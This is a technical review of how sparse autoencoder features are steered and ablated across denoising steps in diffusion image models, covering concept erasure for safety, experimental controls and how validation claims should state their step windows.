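A timestep counts as active if the feature is among the 20 strongest there for at least some of the training images. The comparison covered six raw channels and six SAE features, with one grid of images for each group. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results by eye and describe these cases:

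| What they steered | Active timesteps only, compared with all timesteps |
|---|---|
| Raw channel 19 | More recognisable, with a bird |
| Raw channel 22 | Less washed out |
| Raw channels 25 and 26 | No clear difference |
| SAE feature 27 | No collapse into a flat colour |

They conclude that using only the active timesteps was slightly but consistently better, and they kept that setting for both methods. The two draws are uninformative about timing because those channels were active over nearly the whole range, which made the two conditions almost identical.

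The rule for setting steering strength makes the contrast smaller for SAE features as well. Szokalski and Modrzejewski set the strength at each timestep to a constant times the feature's largest activation on the training data at that timestep. If a feature is never active at some timestep, its largest activation is zero and steering adds nothing there. The two conditions therefore differ only at timesteps where the feature is sometimes active but never in the top 20, so the comparison does not test strong steering at timesteps where the feature is never active.

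Steering at all timesteps also applies at least as much total steering as the shorter condition, so the washed-out images and flat colours could result from too much total steering. Steering only at the inactive timesteps, or lowering the strength in the longer condition until the totals match, would help distinguish these explanations.

A feature can also respond most strongly at a timestep where it is active less often. One SAE feature for human figures had activity peaks at timesteps 121, 381 and 621. After optimisation, its activation reached 1.8 at the first peak, 3.4 at the second and 6.7 at the third, even though the feature was active less often at the third peak than at the other two. At timestep 121, the method produced a plain image with no visible figure.

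Another feature responded to diagonal compositions. Optimised images showed diagonal strokes at every activity peak, but steering produced greyish-beige patterns with no consistent diagonal. Szokalski and Modrzejewski steered only at active timesteps, so choosing steps by activity was not enough to make the feature's meaning visible in a generated image. Their evidence covers one layer of one model, and they calibrated the method on the first 30 channels and the first 30 SAE features.

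### "Later timesteps" in safety steering

In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) use SAEs to steer two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, away from unsafe images. They state that intervening at later timesteps makes images safer and changes them more. This seems to contradict the U-Net experiments, where late edits in Stable Diffusion v1.4 changed the image least.

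"Later timesteps" most likely means more denoising steps here. Xue and colleagues also say that images often become safer at later timesteps without any steering, when there is no intervention to time. Their strongest result comes from the setting "Repel 0.6 + 50 steps", which combines a steering strength with a step count. They do not describe turning the steering on or off during a run. They might instead have compared partly denoised images from different points in a run, but that would not test when to intervene either.

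The intervention in these examples may be in the text encoder rather than the denoising network, because Xue and colleagues present them as an extension of another comparison in which they steer the text encoder. The encoder turns the prompt into vectors without using the noisy latent, and the denoising network then uses those vectors throughout the run. If the examples for different timesteps use the same method, the intervention isn't applied at any particular denoising step.

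The evidence is example images without scores. Xue and colleagues identify only one prompt, "zombie apocalypse, 1900's photo", and say that their case studies use one image per prompt and a single fixed seed. In the image they consider safest, people in suits have replaced the zombies. One such case cannot show that the step count or the timing has a general effect.

More steps do not automatically mean a stronger intervention. A 50-step run receives 2.5 times as many pushes as a 20-step run, but each push acts over a smaller fall in noise. In the notation of the linear formula, the schedule factors of a run always add up to the same total:

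$$\sum_k \kappa_k = \sigma_{\text{end}} - \sigma_{\text{start}}$$

A constant change to the noise prediction therefore contributes about the same total shift in both runs, before later steps act on it. The dose adds up only the strengths, so it would be 2.5 times as large in the longer run. The dose is reasonable for comparing windows within one run but misleading for comparing runs with different numbers of steps.

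So the safety study does not conflict with the U-Net results, because it tested something different. It provides better evidence about the effect of location in the network. Xue and colleagues steered FLUX.1 Dev at one location at a time, using SAEs adapted to sexual content, and generated 10 images for each of 4,703 risky prompts. Automatic classifiers flagged 24.7% of the images as unsafe without steering. Steering the text encoder reduced this to 20.5%, and steering a middle block reduced it to 18.9%, but steering a block near the output reduced it only to 24.4%.

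The middle block keeps text and image in separate streams that exchange information, while the later block processes them together. As in SDXL, an intervention's success depends on where in the network it is applied. Xue and colleagues say they did not trace the effect to details such as timesteps, so their results cannot show whether the best block changes during the run.

### What steering at every step leaves open

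In their D-Scope experiments, Xu and colleagues hold one feature direction fixed and add it at every denoising step, within the area of the object they want to change:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

Here $h_{t,p}$ is the activation at step $t$ and position $p$, $M_p$ is 1 inside the chosen area and 0 outside it, and $\hat u$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. $R(t)$ is the typical size of the activations at step $t$, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the intervention relative to $R(t)$.

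They tested 1,000 edits, such as making a dress red or a table wooden. For each edit, they used a text query to find a feature, then tried several strengths and kept the one that brought the area closest to the target description. This selection favours steering, but the comparison with other directions is still informative. In SANA, the best dictionary achieved 86% of the improvement from a dense direction calculated from a pair of images with and without the edit.

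This is good evidence that a single fixed direction can control an attribute in a diffusion transformer, but it does not show which steps are responsible. A total effect of 6 could come from contributions of 6, 0 and 0 in the early, middle and late stages, or from 2, 2 and 2. It could also come from 8, 2 and −4, where late steering works against the edit. An experiment that steers at every step cannot distinguish these cases.

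Xu and colleagues also report results for SANA-Sprint, a one-step model distilled from SANA, using the same dictionaries for both. With the better of their two search methods, the average improvement in the target area was similar, at 0.0306 for SANA-Sprint and 0.0284 for SANA. But SANA changed more outside that area, with an average LPIPS of about 0.24, compared with 0.16 for SANA-Sprint.

Early steering may cause some of that extra change. Its effect can spread beyond the masked area over the many remaining steps of a long run, and it may alter the composition before the object has settled. A one-step model has no later steps for this to happen in. But the models also differ in other ways, and the best steering strength may not be the same for both. The dense direction also caused more change outside the mask in SANA (0.22 compared with 0.15), so the difference is not specific to SAE features.

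Surkov and colleagues leave the same question open in their transformer experiments. They trained an SAE on layer 18 of a one-step version of FLUX and used its features in runs of 4 and 25 steps. They added each feature to the output of every layer from 18 onwards, and varied the strength but not the step window. Their examples show that features from a one-step transformer can affect longer runs, but not how much each layer or step contributes to the effect.

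Guo and colleagues ran the closest test of timing in a transformer. They moved a fixed pattern between windows in DiT, but they added it to the sampler's update, not to a feature inside the network. SANA would be a convenient model for testing a feature this way, since Xu and colleagues already have the features, masks and scores. Steering in one window at a time would show whether the change in the target area and the unwanted change outside it come from the same steps. If not, a shorter window could keep most of the edit and disturb less of the picture.

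## Ablation: removing features over the whole run or part of it

Ablation is better than steering for testing whether a model uses a feature, because it removes only what is already there. If removing a feature over a range of steps changes the image, the network's activity along the feature's direction at those steps was contributing to the result. Developers also commonly use ablation to stop models from producing nudity or copyrighted characters.

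### Activity and sensitivity

In the formula for the final effect, ablation sets the strength $\beta_k$ to $-z_k$, where $z_k$ is the feature's own strength at step $k$. Collecting the other factors into one term gives

$$\Delta x_{\text{final}} \approx -\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{window}} z_k\,S_k, \qquad S_k = \Phi_{N,k+1}\,\kappa_k\,J_k f$$

Here $z_k$ is the feature's activity and $S_k$ is the image's sensitivity to it, meaning how much one unit of the feature at step $k$ changes the final image. An ablation profile over time shows only their product. Two invented features illustrate the problem:

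| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A: activity | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Feature A: sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature B: activity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature B: sensitivity | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Effect of ablating either one | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Feature A becomes less active during the run, while feature B stays equally active but the output becomes less sensitive to it. Subtracting one unit in each stage would distinguish them, because the effect of a fixed push depends only on sensitivity. The experimenter therefore needs a record of $z_k$, an ablation, and a push of fixed size in the same window. Dividing the ablation effect by the activity is only a rough substitute, because it fails where the feature is inactive and because measures such as LPIPS do not grow in proportion to the size of a change.

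Ablation over many steps is also complicated because removing a feature at one step can change its activity at later steps. Suppose a "dog" feature normally has strength 10 at two consecutive steps. If removing it at the first step makes the latent less dog-like, its strength at the next step might be only 2, leaving little to remove. It might also rise to 12 if the network starts to rebuild the dog from the prompt. The experimenter therefore has to record the feature's activity in both the ablated run and the normal one.

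### Choosing what to remove

Methods for removing concepts differ in how they deal with features that come and go. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained SAEs on activations from all 50 denoising steps, one for objects (block up.1.1) and one for styles (up.1.2). Their model was a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 styles. They score each feature separately at each timestep:

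$$\text{score}_i(t) = \frac{\mu_i^{+}(t)}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}(t)} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}(t)}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}(t)}$$

where $\mu_i^{+}(t)$ is the feature's average strength in images with the concept and $\mu_i^{-}(t)$ is its average strength in images without it. A high score means that the feature takes up a larger share of the activity when the concept is present. At every timestep, Cywiński and Deja suppress the features whose scores exceed a chosen percentile. For styles, this is a single feature out of 20,480, and for objects it is 1.9 on average.

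They may therefore remove different features at different steps. A percentile threshold also selects something at every step, even if no feature is very specific to the concept. The highest scores fall during the run, so the features selected later are less distinctive by this measure.

Lei and Yao average the same kind of score over the steps and choose one set of ten features per block. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also chooses one set for the whole run, but it multiplies a feature's average strength by the fraction of steps at which the feature is among the most active. For example, a feature with strength 10 in ten of 50 steps and zero elsewhere has the same average strength, 2, as a feature with strength 2 throughout. If each is among the most active whenever it is on, the first scores 0.4 and the second scores 2. This rule favours features that last, so it is likely to miss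 those that the network uses only early or only late.

Jiang and colleagues report that their selected features distinguish prompts with nudity from those without it throughout the run, with an average AUC above 0.8 (0.5 would be chance). Some of that persistence is due to their having chosen persistent features.

*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) uses labels during training to concentrate each concept in one feature, and removes only that feature. This keeps the feature's identity fixed, which a test of timing requires, but doesn't make the feature equally specific at every step. At ten timesteps, cats and dogs shared the same most active feature, both in SAeUron and in the main version of SAEmnesia, so removing "cat" at those steps could also remove "dog".

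### Going past zero

None of the main removal procedures that work during generation stops at plain ablation. In SAeUron, a selected feature that exceeds its usual strength gets a new one:

$$z' = \gamma\,\mu^{+}(t)\,z, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

Cywiński and Deja set $\gamma$ to −1 for styles and to values between −1 and −30 for objects. The formula multiplies the current strength by the average strength, so the intervention is much larger at steps where the feature is active. For example, with $\gamma=-10$, if the average and current strengths are both 1, the new strength is −10, a change of 11. If both are 2, the new strength is −40, a change of 42, which is nearly four times as large.

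Guidance adds its own dependence on time. At generation, the SAE in SAeUron processes both the prompted and the unprompted pass. If the feature has strengths $z_c$ and $z_u$ in the two passes, and one unit shifts the noise prediction by $\delta$ in either, plain ablation shifts the guided prediction by

$$-\big[w\,z_c - (w-1)\,z_u\big]\,\delta$$

At a guidance scale of 9, which Cywiński and Deja used to collect activations, a feature with $z_c=10$ and $z_u=0$ gives a shift of size $90\delta$. If $z_u$ rises to 8, the shift drops to $26\delta$, even though $z_c$ has not changed. Such a rise is plausible, since Cywiński and Deja could identify the object more accurately from the unprompted pass's features alone as denoising progressed, presumably because the latent increasingly showed it. An ablation in both passes could therefore seem to lose its effect late in the run partly because of guidance.

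Lei and Yao scale their erasure by a weight for each step as well as by each feature's current strength. They take the step weights from the part of the SAE that adjusts for the timestep and rescale them to average 1 over the run. The SAE learned these adjustments to reconstruct activations, not to erase concepts, so a high weight does not mean that removal works well at that step. They also weight the ten features by rank. With their erasure strength of 5 for nudity and a step weight of 1, the top feature goes from $z$ to $-4z$, while the tenth falls only by half.

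Large negative strengths can push activations outside the range the network normally produces. The image may then change because the activation is abnormal, even if the model didn't need the feature. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses SAE features only to find the positions that contain a concept, then replaces the activations there with concept-free ones from elsewhere in the same grid. This keeps activations within their usual range, but it replaces the whole activation at each position, so it doesn't test the effect of a single feature.

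### Removal over the whole run

Lei and Yao applied their erasure in four blocks at all 50 steps of SDXL. They tested it on I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted the images in which the detector NudeNet found exposed body parts. NudeNet flagged 139 images without the intervention and only one of them with it, because of a visible foot.

The same detector selected and scored these images, so the count could only fall or stay the same. Any edit that disturbed borderline images would lower it, although this is unlikely to account for a drop from 139 to 1. Lei and Yao also used a separate set of 142 prompts from earlier work, where the number of flagged images fell from 59 to 1. The other 83 images in that set were not flagged originally, so this test could have revealed new cases of nudity, but at most one appeared.

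Using a single detector also limits the conclusion. If NudeNet wrongly flagged an original image, a clean result afterwards counts as a successful removal, and so does any nudity it misses afterwards. The results support the claim that suppressing these features throughout the run nearly eliminates what NudeNet detects, but they do not show which of the 50 steps mattered.

In a test closer to plain ablation, Jiang and colleagues set three groups of nudity features to zero in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and counted detections for each body part.

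| Features set to zero | Armpits | Belly | Breasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| "Armpit" features | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| "Belly" feature | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| "Breast" features | 38 | 52 | 7 |

Each group has its largest effect on the body part it is named after, which is good evidence that the model uses these features. The labels are less certain, because removing the "breast" features eliminated 77 armpit detections, almost as many as the 94 that removing the "armpit" features eliminated. The "breast" features may contribute to nudity in general, or removing them may add clothes that also cover other body parts. The counts again come from the finished images, so they don't show when the model used the features.

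### Removal in part of the run

Cassano and colleagues come closest to restricting suppression to a window of steps. Their method can run the original model unchanged for the first steps before suppression begins. They suppress at every step in their benchmark tests, but only in the final 25 steps for their main example images, "to reduce artifacts". In these images, objects such as bears and sandwiches disappear while the style remains.

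If these runs had 50 steps, like the ones from which Cassano and colleagues collected activations, the objects disappeared even though suppression began only halfway through. This result may still be compatible with the finding of Tinaz and colleagues that mid-run edits rarely moved an object, because removing an object's identity is a different task from moving it. Cassano and colleagues also edited a block in the expanding half of the U-Net instead of the bottleneck. An object's position could be settled by the halfway point while the network still needs the feature to make the object look like a bear.

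The reduction in artifacts has two possible explanations. Early suppression may do more damage, since early changes can alter the whole composition, or the shorter window may help only because the features are suppressed in half as many steps. Suppressing the same features only in the first 25 steps would separate these explanations, but Cassano and colleagues did not report that condition. They also did not score the late-only images.

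PEAK applies its early window during training rather than image generation. Jiang and colleagues retrain the denoising network to stop it activating the target features, so generating an image doesn't require an SAE. During retraining, they run the original model for one to eight steps, then compare its features with the retrained model's on the resulting noisy latent. The training therefore penalises the target features only near the start of the run.

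On I2P, this reduced the number of body-part detections from 582 to 6. As a control, Jiang and colleagues trained the network to suppress seven random features, which left 619 detections, so the choice of features mattered. The retrained weights act at every step, and training on early latents may also have changed what the network does later, so the result doesn't show that early suppression alone is enough to prevent nudity. One could test this by using the retrained network for the first eight steps and the original for the rest, then the other way round.

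### What survives removal

Erasure failures offer some indirect evidence about timing. When Lei and Yao removed a horse or a motorcycle, something else, such as a person, often took its place, with the same shape or position. They attribute this to coarse structure that forms early in denoising and then persists.

That explanation fits the other evidence on layout, but suppression was active from the first step, so the outline's early formation alone does not explain why it survived. The "horse" features may have been weak in the first steps, leaving little to subtract. Other features may have encoded the outline. The prompt also still described a horse, and it enters the network in blocks that Lei and Yao did not edit. Measuring the horse features' strength in the first few steps would help distinguish these possibilities.

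In another example, Lei and Yao removed a green truck and the background turned green. They take this as a sign that the network represents the object and its colour partly separately. The model might also assign colour after it determines the objects, so the green is applied to whatever remains in the image. However, the prompt supplies the word "green" at every step, so the colour could spread even if the model handled object and colour at the same time.

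Lei and Yao found styles (cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e, Van Gogh and watercolour) harder to remove than objects. Increasing the number of features from 10 to 50 per block weakened the styles but did not fully remove them. Removal worked better on the prompts they had used to select the features, so they concluded that the main difficulty is finding the right features. They exclude any feature active more than 90% of the time in a block, which can discard features for scene-wide lighting and colour.

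Averaging over steps may make the search harder. A style feature that scores 0.03 in ten mid-run steps and zero in the other 40 would average 0.006 and rank below a less specific feature that scores 0.01 throughout. SAeUron, which selects features separately at each step, removed styles well enough that the benchmark's classifier failed to recognise the target style in 97% of images. The comparison is only suggestive, because Cywiński and Deja trained their SAE on the benchmark's styles and edited a different model and block, but it does show that styles do not always resist removal.

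Lei and Yao also retrained their SAE without the part that adjusts for the timestep. In one example, the retrained version suppressed a horse more strongly than the original did but left a conspicuous artifact. In another, both versions removed a train. Retraining changed the dictionary as well as the step weights, so either change could have caused the artifact. Setting all the step weights to 1 in the original SAE would isolate their effect.

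The adjustment made little difference to which features they selected. When they shifted the range of steps used for selection, the overlap between the old and new sets was 0.735 with the adjustment and 0.720 without it, measured as shared features divided by features in either set. For sets of ten, that is about 8.5 and 8.4 shared features.

### Early-only and late-only ablation

None of these four methods comes with a comparison of early-only and late-only ablation of the same feature.

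| Method | How it selects features | When it suppresses them |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja) | Separately at each step | Every step |
| SAEmnesia (Cassano and colleagues) | One fixed feature for most concepts | Every step in benchmarks, final 25 steps in the main examples |
| PEAK (Jiang and colleagues) | One set, favouring persistent features | Through weights retrained on latents from the first eight steps |
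| SharedSAE (Lei and Yao) | One set per block, averaged over steps | All 50 steps, with a weight for each |

Whole-run removal could succeed because of its effect at early steps, late steps or both. Early removal might be enough if it stops the object from forming, since the feature would then have nothing to respond to later. Late removal might be enough if the network needs the feature to turn a rough shape into a recognisable object. Or neither might be enough alone, because the prompt can restore the object after early removal, and the latent already shows the object by the time late removal begins. It is also unknown whether removal causes artifacts and unwanted changes to the rest of the picture at the same steps where it works.

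A direct test would start several runs from the same noise and prompt, and ablate one fixed feature early, late, throughout or not at all. SAEmnesia's single features and the entries in Lei and Yao's dictionary would both be suitable. If the feature returned to its normal strength after early-only ablation and the object still appeared, the network would have recovered the concept in the remaining steps. If the feature stayed weak and the object was missing, the early activity would have been necessary for that image.

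## How a validation claim should state its step window

A claim such as "this feature makes pictures look like cartoons" usually depends on four sets of denoising steps:

- **Training window:** the steps whose activations the researchers used to train the SAE.
- **Selection window:** the steps they used to label the feature or pick it from the dictionary.
- **Intervention window:** the steps at which they changed the feature.
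- **Conclusion window:** the steps to which they extend the result.

Causal evidence comes only from the steps where researchers intervene, so using different steps for the SAE, the label or the conclusion adds an assumption. If the SAE was trained on other steps, the researchers assume that its directions still fit the network's activity where they intervene. If the label was based on other steps, they assume that it still describes the feature. If the conclusion covers more steps than the intervention did, they assume that the effect would be the same at the untested steps.

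### What five projects report

| Project | Training | Selection | Intervention | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinaz and colleagues | First, middle and last step, one dictionary each | Activity at the same three steps, compared with finished images | $t$ from 1.0 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0 | Early, middle and final stages, with similar behaviour expected in other models |
| Surkov and colleagues | One-step runs | One-step images for captions, an average over steps for RIEBench | Four-step runs of SDXL Turbo and nine windows of 25-step SDXL runs | Multi-step generation, with later effects in up.0.1 than in down.2.1 |
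| Lei and Yao | All 50 steps | An average over selected steps (which steps: not stated) | All 50 steps | Any denoising step |
| Xu and colleagues | One-step runs | One-step images | Every step | Edits over the whole run |
| Cywiński and Deja (SAeUron) | All 50 steps | Each step separately | Every step | Removal over the whole run |

The windows are easy to confuse even when a paper reports them. Tinaz and colleagues head the columns of their quadrant results with $t=1.0$, $0.5$ and $0.0$. They trained the dictionaries at these points, but the edits lasted 20, 20 and 10 steps. Someone who read only that table could conclude that editing just the first step is enough to place an object.

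Their edits also use the encoder outside its training window. In the early stage, an encoder trained only on the first step produces the SAE code that scales each push. If it produces larger codes for the less familiar activations at step 15, the push grows during the window even though $\beta$ stays the same.

Surkov and colleagues' work has a smaller mismatch. They checked how well their dictionaries reconstruct SDXL's activations in 20-step runs but intervened in 25-step runs. Step 10 is halfway through a 20-step run but 40% of the way through a 25-step run.

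The widest conclusion is in the abstract of Lei and Yao, which describes their dictionary as enabling "concept analysis and erasure at any covered block and denoising step". An experimenter can use the dictionary to subtract a feature at any single step, but the erasure results all come from subtracting features at all 50 steps. The paper also doesn't specify whether the erasure changes the prompted guidance pass, the unprompted pass or both, and its derivation covers all three cases.

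In both Xu and colleagues' work and SAeUron, the intervention and conclusion windows match because each window covers the whole run. Xu and colleagues also recommend re-evaluating a dictionary whenever someone reuses it in another generation setting. This makes sense for a new step window too, because the network then receives inputs with a different amount of noise.

### Selecting features from a shifted window

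Lei and Yao tested how much their choice of features depends on the selection window. For each of eight kinds of object, they ranked the features in each block and kept the top ten. They then changed one part of the procedure, selected the top ten again, and measured the Jaccard overlap between the two sets (the number of shared features divided by the number in either set).

If two sets of ten share $s$ features, they contain $20-s$ different features in total. The overlap and the number of shared features are therefore

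$$J = \frac{s}{20-s}, \qquad s = \frac{20J}{1+J}$$

| What changed | Overlap, shared dictionary | Features in common out of ten | Overlap, one-step dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts (two random halves) | 0.811 | 9.0 | 0.803 |
| Range of steps | 0.735 | 8.5 | Not applicable |
| Random seed | 0.525 | 6.9 | 0.737 |

An overlap of 0.735 means that one or two of the ten features change when the window moves. The value is an average over concepts, so it can fall between the overlaps possible for a single pair of sets, which are 0.667 with eight shared features and 0.818 with nine.

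Replacing one or two features could have a small or large effect depending on their rank, because the erasure method gives the top feature a weight of 1, the second 0.9, and so on down to 0.1. The last two features account for 0.3 of the total weight of 5.5, or about 5%, while the first two account for 1.9, or about 35%. These are only shares of the weights, since the edit also depends on how active each feature is. The Jaccard overlap is the same whichever two are replaced, and it stays at 1 if the same ten features change order.

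Lei and Yao do not give the size of the shift, so the overlap of 0.735 is hard to interpret. Suppose they had selected features from steps 0 to 40 and then from steps 10 to 50. The two windows would share 30 of their 40 steps, so the averages behind the rankings would come largely from the same activations. The same overlap would be much stronger evidence of stability if the windows had no steps in common. Until someone reports that comparison, the test supports stability under a shift of unknown size but not stability between early and late denoising.

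Changing the random seed replaced about three features out of ten, more than shifting the window did. Lei and Yao suggest that random differences build up over a 50-step run, which would explain why one-step dictionaries are less sensitive to the seed. They therefore average over several seeds in all their experiments. Anyone comparing two windows should do the same, or at least use the same seeds for both. Otherwise, a change of seed could be mistaken for a change over time.

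### A minimum statement

The list below is a proposal based on problems in the experiments so far. If a validation claim leaves out any item, two quite different experiments could support the same wording.

| State | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model and sampler | The noise schedule and update rule determine how a changed prediction moves the latent |
| Number of steps | More steps mean more pushes, and more chances for the network to respond to them |
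| Intervention window, in step numbers and noise levels | Step numbers have no fixed meaning across samplers |
| Training and selection windows | The direction or label may not fit other steps |
| Block | Two blocks may respond in different windows |
| Guidance pass | At a guidance scale of 7.5, this choice can change the effect of the same nominal strength by a factor of 14 |
| Strength per step and dose | A weaker intervention can look like a worse window |
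| Measure | Some measures detect any visible change, while others miss a duplicated object |
| Result in every window tried | The best window alone doesn't show whether the effect depends on timing |
| Controls | Some steps may be sensitive to any push, whatever its direction |

Reporting every window tested also guards against mistaking chance successes for real effects. Suppose an experimenter tries a useless feature in three windows at five strengths, for 15 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false success. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is $1-0.95^{15}$, or about 54%. If a paper showed only that success, the feature would seem to work specifically in that window.

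The strength per step needs a unit because activations change in size during the run. Xu and colleagues set it relative to the typical size of the activations at each step. If typical activations have size 50 early and 100 late, a relative strength of 0.2 adds a vector of length 10 early and 20 late. Lei and Yao instead use one scale per block for the whole run, so the same strength adds a vector of the same length at every step, which disturbs small activations more. Either choice is reasonable, but "equal strength at every step" means something different in each.

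A dose should also reflect what the experimenter actually added. Lei and Yao cap their edits, so the nominal strength overstates the change at steps where the cap applies.

### Matching doses and directions

Two controls separate the effect of timing from the effects of size and direction. The first is to repeat the intervention in other windows at the same total dose. This is simplest with windows of equal length, because the strength per step then matches too. If one window has 20 steps and another has 10, an experimenter has to double the strength in the shorter one to equalise the dose, and doubling the strength may not double the effect.

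Testing each step window at a single intervention strength is not enough, because the effect can level off as strength increases. In an example from Xu and colleagues, doubling the relative strength from 0.15 to 0.30 did not bring the edited region any closer to the target description, but it nearly doubled the visible change outside that region. If the effect has leveled off in two windows, they will look equally good at the higher strength, even if one reaches that effect at a much lower strength. Testing at least two strengths in each window would reveal this difference.

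The second control is to add a random direction of equal size, in the same block and at the same steps. Here is an invented example, with the average change in the image measured by LPIPS:

| | Early | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Random direction | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Both the feature and a random push change the image more in the early window, but most of the effect specific to the feature occurs in the middle window. Tinaz and colleagues report an early LPIPS of 0.653 for their style edits. Without a random push of the same size as a control, it is unclear how much of that change is specific to the feature. The "Random Baseline" in their quadrant results is the 25% chance of guessing the right quadrant, so it doesn't measure the effect of a random push.

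To match the size of an edit that adds several features at once, the random direction should have the length of the features' vector sum, multiplied by the same strength. Twenty directions of length 1 at right angles to one another add up to a vector of length about 4.5. If their average cosine similarity is 0.1, the sum has length about 7.6.

A random direction may also be too easy to beat, because the network may respond weakly to most directions, as they resemble nothing it normally computes. An unrelated feature from the same dictionary is a harder comparison because the SAE uses it to describe real activations. A claim that a "dog" feature places dogs in the image is more convincing if a "teapot" feature of the same size doesn't place dogs there too.

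### Converting a window between samplers

Consider a sampler that takes four steps, starting at timesteps 1000, 750, 500 and 250. With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, its steps correspond to the following parts of an evenly spaced 50-step run:

| Step in the four-step run | Timesteps | Noise level | Approximate steps in a 50-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1000 to 750 | 157 to 17 | 0 to 12 |
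| Second | 750 to 500 | 17 to 3.4 | 12 to 24 |
| Third | 500 to 250 | 3.4 to 0.95 | 24 to 37 |
| Fourth | 250 to 0 | 0.95 to 0 | 37 to 50 |

The second step of a 50-step run is almost pure noise, but the second step of a four-step run begins about a quarter of the way through. Stating the window as a fraction of the run doesn't fully solve this problem. The first 20 steps of 50 correspond to the first 1.6 steps of four, and an experimenter can't intervene in part of a step, so the intervention would have to stop after one step and cover too little of the original window, or after two and cover too much.

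An experimenter can convert a window to a new sampler by looking up the noise levels at the window's two ends and choosing the steps whose inputs fall between them. On this schedule, the first 20 steps of the long run end at a noise level of about 6. In the four-step run, the first two steps have inputs above that level, at 157 and 17, so they are the closest match, although the second step continues down to 3.4.

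Sometimes a window that contains steps in one sampler contains none in another. Between noise levels 15 and 4, the long run has about ten steps, but the four-step sampler never calls the network. We therefore can't directly predict the effect in the short run from the result of the long one.

A validation claim needs to state the number of steps as well as the noise levels, because experiments can differ even where their noise levels match. Between levels 17 and 3.4, the long run calls the network 12 or 13 times, while the short run calls it once. In the long run, each call can strengthen or undo the change made by the previous call.

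The timestep doesn't reliably indicate the noise level. Xu and colleagues generate images with Nitro-1-PixArt, a distilled diffusion transformer, in a single step at timestep 400. A 50-step run would reach that timestep after about 29 steps, at a noise level of about 2 on Ho and colleagues' schedule. But a one-step model has to start from pure noise, so timestep 400 makes its first and only step look like one from the middle of a longer run.

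A window stated in noise levels does not transfer exactly between models whose latents differ in size. If one latent has twice the height and width of another, each part of the scene covers four times as many positions. Averaging over four times as many independent noise values halves the noise, so the layout remains visible at a higher noise level. A window from the model with the smaller latent is therefore only a starting point for finding the corresponding window in the other.

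### Rewriting a claim about a dog

Someone who had seen the early edits by Tinaz and colleagues might write: "This feature controls where the dog appears." A version that stays within the results would be:

> In 50-step deterministic runs of Stable Diffusion v1.4, adding all the features labelled with an object's name to one quadrant of the bottleneck block placed the object's centre in that quadrant in 80% of tests, averaged over ten objects. Chance is 25%. These edits covered steps 0 to 20 ($t$ from 1.0 to 0.6) at a nominal strength of 4000 per step, using a dictionary trained on the first step. With dictionaries from later steps, the rate was 35% for steps 20 to 40 at strength 400, and 23% for steps 40 to 50 at strength 1000. The strengths differed between windows, and no test used a random direction.

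The longer version changes the meaning in several places. It replaces "this feature" with a set of features, because the edit used every feature whose list included the object's name, and any one of them might have no effect alone. It replaces "controls" with a description of what happened after the edit, because adding a direction doesn't show that the network normally uses it to place objects.

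The 80% is also an average over ten objects, only one of which is the dog. Tinaz and colleagues show edited images in which the dog moves, but they don't report a success rate for dogs. The other nine objects could produce an 80% average even if the dog never moved, though dogs probably did much better than that, given the example images.

Even the longer version omits the number of images and doesn't explicitly state the guidance pass. It also gives the window in the paper's own time variable, so anyone converting it to another sampler would first have to work out the noise levels from the model's schedule.

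Testing each window at equal doses and with a random direction could make a shorter claim possible again. If dogs moved in 80% of early tests and 25% of middle ones at several matched doses, it would be fair to write that, in that model and block, these features can place a dog early in the run but not in the middle.

### What a null result refutes

How strongly a null result counts against a claim depends on whether the claim is about every step window or at least one. "Adding this feature makes the image more cartoonish at any step" is about every window, so one well-run test that finds no effect refutes it. "Adding this feature can make the image more cartoonish" is true if the effect occurs in a single window, so finding no effect in the last ten steps is hardly any evidence against it.

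A failure in one step window can also be specific to the chosen feature, and a better-chosen feature for the same concept might work there. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of finding a feature from a text query. The direct method selects features that match "red dress", while the contrastive method selects features that distinguish "red dress" from "dress". With the same dictionaries in SANA, the contrastive method raised the average improvement in the target region from 0.0198 to 0.0284.

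The more images a test uses, the smaller the effects a null result can rule out. If the 23% that Tinaz and colleagues report for late layout edits came from 40 images, a rough 95% interval would run from 10% to 36%, so a modest real effect would still be possible. With 400 images, the interval would run from 19% to 27%, and only a very small effect would be possible. A report of a null result should therefore include the number of images and an interval. For ablation, it should also include a record of the feature's activity in the window.

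A null result in one step window is more informative if the same intervention works in another. If intervening on a feature fails in the late steps but works in the middle steps, with the same strength and code, then a bug or a meaningless direction is unlikely to explain the failure. If the intervention works in no window, either could still explain it.

### Labels made from finished images

An experiment can also seem to fail because the feature's label describes the wrong thing. Tinaz and colleagues label features by the objects in finished images, so the label for a feature from the first step records what later appeared at the feature's location in the image.

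Suppose a first-step feature responds to a compact dark shape in the lower half of the picture. In the labelling images such shapes often become dogs, so the feature gets the label "dog". An experimenter then adds it to a run with the prompt "a cat on a sofa", and a cat appears in that spot. A test for dogs would record a failure, although the feature again placed a shape that the prompt later turned into an animal.

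These labels also consist only of object names, so they can't describe a feature as "diagonal edges" or "bright at the top".

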